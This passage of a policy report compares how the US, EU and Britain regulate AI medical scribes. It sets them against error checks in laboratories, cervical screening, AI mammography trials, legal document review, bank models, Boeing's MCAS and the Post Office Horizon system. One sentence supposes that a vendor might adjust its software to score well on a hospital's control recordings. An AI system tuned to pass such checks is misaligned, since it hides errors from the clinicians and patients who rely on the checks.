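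Vendors also have duties under two NHS safety standards in England. They have to identify how their software could harm patients and appoint a clinician to oversee that work, and the organisation that installs the software has to do the same for its own setting. These standards can apply even if the software is not a medical device. Dividing the work this way is sensible because the vendor can study how often its software leaves out allergies, while the hospital can find out whether its doctors have time to check. But the standards depend on the quality of the paperwork, which no regulator has to approve before sale.

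British treatment of AI scribes seems to have become more lenient. In 2025, NHS England expected scribes that used generative AI to summarise consultations to count as medical devices. By 2026, a scribe could avoid that classification if a clinician reviewed its output. British vendors therefore benefit from much the same assumption about clinician review as American vendors of exempt decision support software.

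Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has become stricter about products that do count as devices. Since June 2025, their makers have had to meet stronger requirements for monitoring them in use and reporting serious incidents. The agency has also long planned to move more software into higher risk classes, which would require an outside review instead of the maker's own declaration. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health care organisations and individuals.

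British product liability law dates from 1987 and follows the old EU directive, so it is unclear whether the law covers software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of it in 2025. Northern Ireland, however, has to adopt the new EU directive by the same deadline as EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

### The missing allergy under three sets of rules

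The table assumes that a hospital buys an AI scribe in late December 2026, after the American disclosure rule has ended, and that the vendor first sold the product that month. The scribe leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of the note, the doctor signs it, and the patient later has a severe reaction.

| Question | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone independent review the scribe before sale? | Probably not, if it counts as administrative support | Only if it is a medical device above the lowest class | Not if a clinician reviews its summaries |
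| What does the hospital learn about its errors? | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires, unless the scribe is a device | NHS England expects it to obtain the rates of errors and omissions |
| Who has to check the note? | The doctor who signs it | The doctor, under national rules | The clinician, under professional rules and NHS guidance |
| Who may have to pay? | The doctor or hospital if careless; the vendor if the patient can prove a defect and the court treats software as a product | The vendor if the scribe is defective, even if it was not careless; the doctor or hospital if careless | Usually the NHS if its staff were careless; the vendor's position is unclear |

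All three rely on the doctor to notice the omission. The British hospital is the most likely to know the scribe's error rate in advance, because NHS England expects it to ask. The European patient has the best chance of making the vendor pay, at least in a country that has adopted the directive on time. This gives the vendor a financial reason to reduce omissions.

American rules may be stricter than the EU's for some tools. The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, so it would probably regulate the emergency triage tool today. If the same tool only ranked patients and made no clinical assessment, it might need no outside review in the EU, even after the high-risk duties start.

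## How regulated professions handle tools with known error rates

None of the American, European or British rules requires a hospital to measure how many of an AI scribe's errors its doctors catch. Laboratories, screening programmes, law firms, banks and aircraft makers have relied for decades on other tools that sometimes fail, and most have firmer arrangements for catching the failures. To compare these arrangements, it helps to ask who measures the error rate, who decides what rate is tolerable, how much checking people have to do, and who answers for the errors that get through.

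### Laboratory tests

A doctor can't tell from a blood glucose result whether the machine measured the sample correctly. Rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 therefore require American laboratories to test the machine.

Before a laboratory uses a new test on patients, it must confirm that the test performs as well there as the manufacturer claims, even if the FDA has cleared it. Hospitals have no equivalent duty for an AI scribe. Laboratories also generally run at least two control samples with known contents on each day of testing. If a control result is wrong, staff can't release patients' results until they have dealt with the problem.

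An outside organisation then checks the laboratory's accuracy through proficiency testing. For most substances, it sends five samples three times a year without revealing what is in them, and staff must test them the same way as patients' samples. The government sets the acceptable error. For glucose it is 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is larger, so if the true level is 200, any result from 184 to 216 counts as right. The laboratory must get at least four of the five right to pass. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it may have to stop offering the test.

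Proficiency testing with five samples per round uses too few to reveal occasional errors. A laboratory that got a random 10% of its results wrong would still pass about 92% of rounds. The testing is better at finding faults that affect every sample, such as a badly calibrated machine. It can't detect a tube labeled with the wrong patient's name, because the machine will still measure the blood accurately. The laboratory and its director are responsible for the results, while the doctor is mostly expected to notice when a result doesn't fit the patient.

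### Cervical smears

Screening cervical smears is more like reviewing AI drafts, because a screener has to look through many normal slides to find a few abnormal ones. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories were rushing this work and missing cancers. In response, the 1988 law limited, among other things, how fast people may screen slides.

A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread them over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit falls proportionally for a shorter day. Within this limit, the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it every six months. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a stricter limit of 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides a day.

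The supervisor learns how well screeners perform partly from a second reading. Before the laboratory reports its results, a senior colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, including some from high-risk patients. This catches few errors directly. If a screener calls 10,000 slides negative in a year and 40 of them are abnormal, a random 10% would include about four of the 40, and the other 36 would be reported as normal. The four mainly help the supervisor estimate the screener's accuracy, and the estimate is rough because luck alone could easily have made the count one or eight.

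Laboratories therefore must also use other evidence. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. Each screener also takes an annual test, usually of ten slides in two hours, with a pass mark of 90%. A screener who calls a slide normal when it shows cancer or a high-grade abnormality fails the test. The test resembles a reliance drill for AI, except that it is compulsory and a screener who keeps failing must stop screening.

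Many laboratories now use imaging systems that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal. The screener looks at those parts and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, from the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, explains how this work counts towards the limit. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the selected parts, and as 1.5 if a full examination follows. If f is the share of slides that need a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, and the daily maximum is

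100 ÷ (0.5 + f).

A screener who fully examines 10% of slides can get through 166 a day, but one who fully examines half can get through only 100, the same as without the machine.

Some specialists think the limits for imaged slides are still too generous. CAP Today has also published the argument that screeners who work faster lose the accuracy they gained from the imaging, and that most of them can't screen 100 slides a day well. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012) agreed that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but warned that changing the number would not be enough. At the time, the limits for the two main imaging systems were 200 and 170 slides a day. The right number is debatable, but the counting method is sensible because it allows for the work the machine leaves to the human. The software company whose reviewers had to approve twice as many changes had no such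 limit, and neither do doctors who sign AI notes.

### Breast screening

American radiologists began using an older kind of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, before anyone had measured its effect well. The FDA approved it in 1998, and within three years 10% of US mammography facilities were using it, according to Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

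Fenton's team examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, NEJM Clinician reports. This means false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN.

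Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) in a larger study of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, after radiologists had had years to get used to the software. The earlier study included only seven facilities, and their radiologists were new to it. Medicare paid extra for mammograms read with CAD, so clinics had a reason to use it whether or not it helped.

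The same kind of software did better in a British trial that used it differently. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, 198 and 199 out of 227, although the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women for further tests. A good result in one workflow may not carry over to another, so a buyer needs to know how a tool performs in the workflow where it will be used.

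The Swedish MASAI trial tested both the AI and the workflow before the country adopted them widely. Screening with AI found more cancers with 44% less reading because of how it divided the work. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings for 53,043 women with AI, or about 1.2 per woman, compared with 2.1 without it.

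The table uses interim results for the women in the AI group who received a score, from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 | One |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | Two |

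The second radiologist's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. The table leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial in which the researchers decided in advance what results they would accept. They could have stopped the trial if, after about 80,000 women had joined, AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was finding 6.1. The method would pass the final test if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, a margin they chose with the saving in radiologists' time in mind. The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, with uncertainty ranging from 35% fewer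 to 18% more. The method therefore passed, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Lång and colleagues expected automation bias and tried to use it. Radiologists saw the score from the start, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. They read each image before seeing the AI's marks, which appeared only on images that scored 8 or more. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

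The trial used one version of the AI, one brand of mammography machine and one reading centre, where most radiologists were experienced. Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists still make the final decision on whether to recall a woman. Swedish patients can seek compensation for avoidable injuries through an insurance scheme without proving negligence.

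Two other prospective studies, in Sweden and South Korea, also had good results but used AI differently. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it assisted a single radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined figure for all three studies but advises readers not to use it, because the studies addressed different questions.

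### Document review in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers often use software that learns from documents they have marked as relevant or irrelevant and then ranks the rest. They read those near the top and leave most of the others unread. Judge Andrew Peck approved this method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. By 2015 he considered it settled that courts would allow it when the side handing over the documents wanted to use it.

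Courts accept some missed documents partly because people miss many too. In Grossman and Cormack (2011), software-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for reviews in which people read every document. Cormack had helped run one of the software-assisted reviews. The comparison also used some of the best ones available, so ordinary firms may do worse.

The share of relevant documents that a review finds is called its recall. If F is the number found and M the number missed, recall is

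F ÷ (F + M).

Nobody can know how many relevant documents were discarded without reading them all, but lawyers can estimate the number with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 200,000 that the software ranks highest, find 80,000 relevant ones and discard the other 800,000 unread. They then read a random 2,000 of the discarded documents (0.25%) and find that 50, or 2.5%, are relevant. That suggests they missed about 20,000 relevant documents, so they found 80,000 out of about 100,000, a recall of 80%. Because the sample might be unrepresentative, the true figure could be between about 75% and 85%.

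A low share of relevant documents in the discarded pile can be misleading. Suppose the lawyers in another case find only 2,000 relevant documents and discard 900,000, of which 0.5% are relevant. The 0.5% sounds better than 2.5%, but they missed 4,500 relevant documents, so recall is only 31%. A vendor that advertises a scribe with "errors in only 0.5% of lines" could mislead buyers in the same way if few lines contain anything important.

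The elusion test also depends on lawyers having correctly judged the documents they read. In 2018, a court hearing a price-fixing case about chicken addressed this by ordering a test of the software and the reviewers together. An expert had to re-examine 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 the software had excluded, without knowing which were which. A hospital could test its scribe and its doctors in much the same way.

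No rule sets a minimum recall for a review. The law requires a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and the two sides negotiate the details or a judge decides them. In a Virginia case over collapsed aircraft hangars, the side using the software proposed a target of 75% recall. The side that hands over the documents usually measures recall, but its opponent has a strong incentive to challenge the result. A lawyer must also certify the search, as with a court filing, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who certifies it improperly.

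Recall measures the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so an email that admits fraud counts the same as a routine invoice. Lawyers can accept this because important facts often appear in more than one document. But a patient's record may mention a penicillin allergy only once, so a tool with high recall could still miss it.

### Models in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default, and they buy many of these models from vendors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risk that a model is wrong. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

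Under both versions, a bank is supposed to validate a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Validators check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 320 default, the bank should find out whether the model is faulty or the economy has changed. Validators need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to do so honestly and enough influence to get it changed.

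A bank chooses its own thresholds for acceptable model performance and checks important models more thoroughly than minor ones. It bears the losses if a model fails, which gives it a reason to be careful, but not always a strong enough one. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives after adopting a new risk model that roughly halved its estimate of how much it might lose. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's reviewers had approved the model under pressure from the team that wanted to use it.

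Bank regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk is lighter than many hospitals might expect. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents the regulators withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

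The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is understandable, since comparing predicted defaults with real ones doesn't work on a drafted letter, but it means the guidance doesn't cover tools whose errors are especially hard to measure. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. By June, regulators were questioning banks about it privately, according to The Daily Record (2026).

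On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. The OCC suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

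Examiners may also consider how often a vendor updates its model and whether the same question can produce different answers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may watch for rare but harmful errors as well as average performance, and that people who supervise an AI system need the "practical ability to intervene". These are good ideas for hospitals too, but the framework is not binding and sets no error rate.

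### Aircraft and the pilot's final authority

Aircraft makers have to meet numerical targets that depend on how bad a failure would be. Under American guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work considerably harder, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer does the calculations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews them, though it delegates much of the review to the manufacturer's own employees. In flight, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it.

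Engineers can't test a system for a billion hours, so they estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works only if the parts fail independently, and engineers also have to make assumptions about how the pilot will respond.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause it. Boeing also left MCAS out of the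 pilots' manual.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The day before the first crash, another crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So pilots could catch the error, but Boeing could not count on every crew to do so.

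American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. A congressional inquiry later reported that in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, while safety guidelines assumed pilots would respond in four. The FDA's exemption for decision support software relies on a similar assumption about doctors.

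US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training, but better training alone would have left MCAS relying on a single sensor. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

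### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office put the responsibility on people who had even less chance of finding the error. From 1999 it required the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of its branches to use Horizon, a conventional (non-AI) accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

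Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed in branch accounts did not exist. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but subpostmasters couldn't see it or get enough transaction data to find out what had gone wrong. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely. Many subpostmasters covered the shortfalls with their own savings. More than 900 people were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

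In 2019 the High Court ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The government has since paid most of the compensation.

Making the subpostmasters pay for shortfalls did not improve Horizon. It also removed much of the pressure to investigate, because the Post Office already had someone to blame. A hospital that treats each missed AI error as a doctor's carelessness could make the same mistake. If the dosing software described earlier hides the date of a blood test, each overdose may look like a separate human error until someone compares the cases.

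### What the successes share

| Tool | Who measures errors | Who sets the tolerable level | Human check | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Laboratory and outside testers | Government | Controls on each day of testing, plus about 15 outside samples a year | Laboratory |
| Cervical smears | Laboratory, plus a yearly test of each screener | Government, with personal limits from the supervisor | At most 100 slides a day, and a second look at 10% of negatives | Laboratory |
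| AI-supported screening in MASAI | Researchers | Researchers, in advance | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI's score | Radiologists and the health service |
| Document review | The side handing over documents | Both sides, or a judge | Random sample of discarded documents | That side and its lawyers |
| Bank models | Bank | Bank | More for important models | Bank |
| Aircraft systems | Manufacturer, with FAA review | FAA | Pilot's response, which Boeing assumed for MCAS | Manufacturer, airline and pilot |
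| Horizon | Fujitsu logged known errors | Nobody | Subpostmaster's own accounts | Subpostmasters, until the courts intervened |

In the arrangements that work well, someone checks the tool's output against an independent answer. Laboratories use control samples, the MASAI trial used later cancer diagnoses, and lawyers reread discarded documents. The amount of human checking is also definite enough that an outsider would notice if it fell. And the organisation that answers for errors can investigate them, unlike the subpostmasters, who had to answer for errors they could not investigate.

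Outsiders usually help set the standard too. Banks are the main exception, and JPMorgan's loss is a good argument for involving outsiders. None of this proves that each rule reduces harm. Of these arrangements, only the one in MASAI was tested as a whole in a large randomised trial, and nobody has run such a trial of the 100-slide limit.

### How far this carries over to AI

Unlike a glucose test, an AI scribe does many jobs, and it may do some well and others badly. A hospital might want separate error rates for allergies, drug doses and diagnoses, in both English and Spanish, which makes six rates. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 cases without an error, or 1,800 cases for all six. That is too much work for a clinic, but not for a vendor or a group of hospitals that share recordings. Recordings with known contents also make omissions easy to detect, because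 a tester who put a penicillin allergy into the conversation knows to look for it in the note.

The 1,800 cases would apply to only one version of the software. A laboratory that changes its method has to verify the new one, but a scribe's vendor can change the model without telling the hospital. Lång and colleagues planned for software updates by storing the trial's mammograms, so that researchers can run new versions of the AI on them and compare the results with the known diagnoses. This can show whether a new version finds the same cancers, but not how radiologists would react to its scores.

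Daily controls would help between major tests. Suppose a hospital runs five recorded consultations through its scribe every morning, each containing an allergy. If an update makes the scribe omit half of all allergies, the controls have a 97% chance of revealing it on the first day. If it omits 5%, the chance is only 23% on the first day, but 99% within 20 working days. The hospital should replace the recordings regularly and keep them from the vendor, which might otherwise adjust its software to do well on those cases.

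Checking a sample of outputs is harder when there is no independent answer to compare them with. A hospital may delete its recordings after each visit for privacy, and then it can no longer find out what the patient said. Checking legal advice or an audit opinion would require another professional to redo the work, and the two might reasonably disagree. An organisation could pay for this in a few dozen cases a year, but not in enough cases to detect rare errors.

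Courts accept output that no one has read if a sample of it is accurate enough. This approach suits work in which only the overall error rate matters. For example, a company that uses AI to sort 100,000 old contracts can tolerate a known share of mistakes. Doctors would still need to check the allergy line for every patient, because a sample that finds very few missed allergies doesn't help the patient whose allergy is missing.

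Workload limits carry over more easily. Notes vary more than slides do, but a hospital could count a routine follow-up as half a note and a complicated admission as two. At the smear screeners' pace of 4.8 minutes per slide, a doctor with 20 notes a day would need 96 minutes to review them, which is more than most could spare. A short note should take far less time. To find the right figure, the hospital could plant errors in drafts, give doctors different amounts of time and see how many errors they catch. It should run the test during a normal clinic, with the usual interruptions, unlike Boeing's tests, which left out the warnings that its pilots would face.
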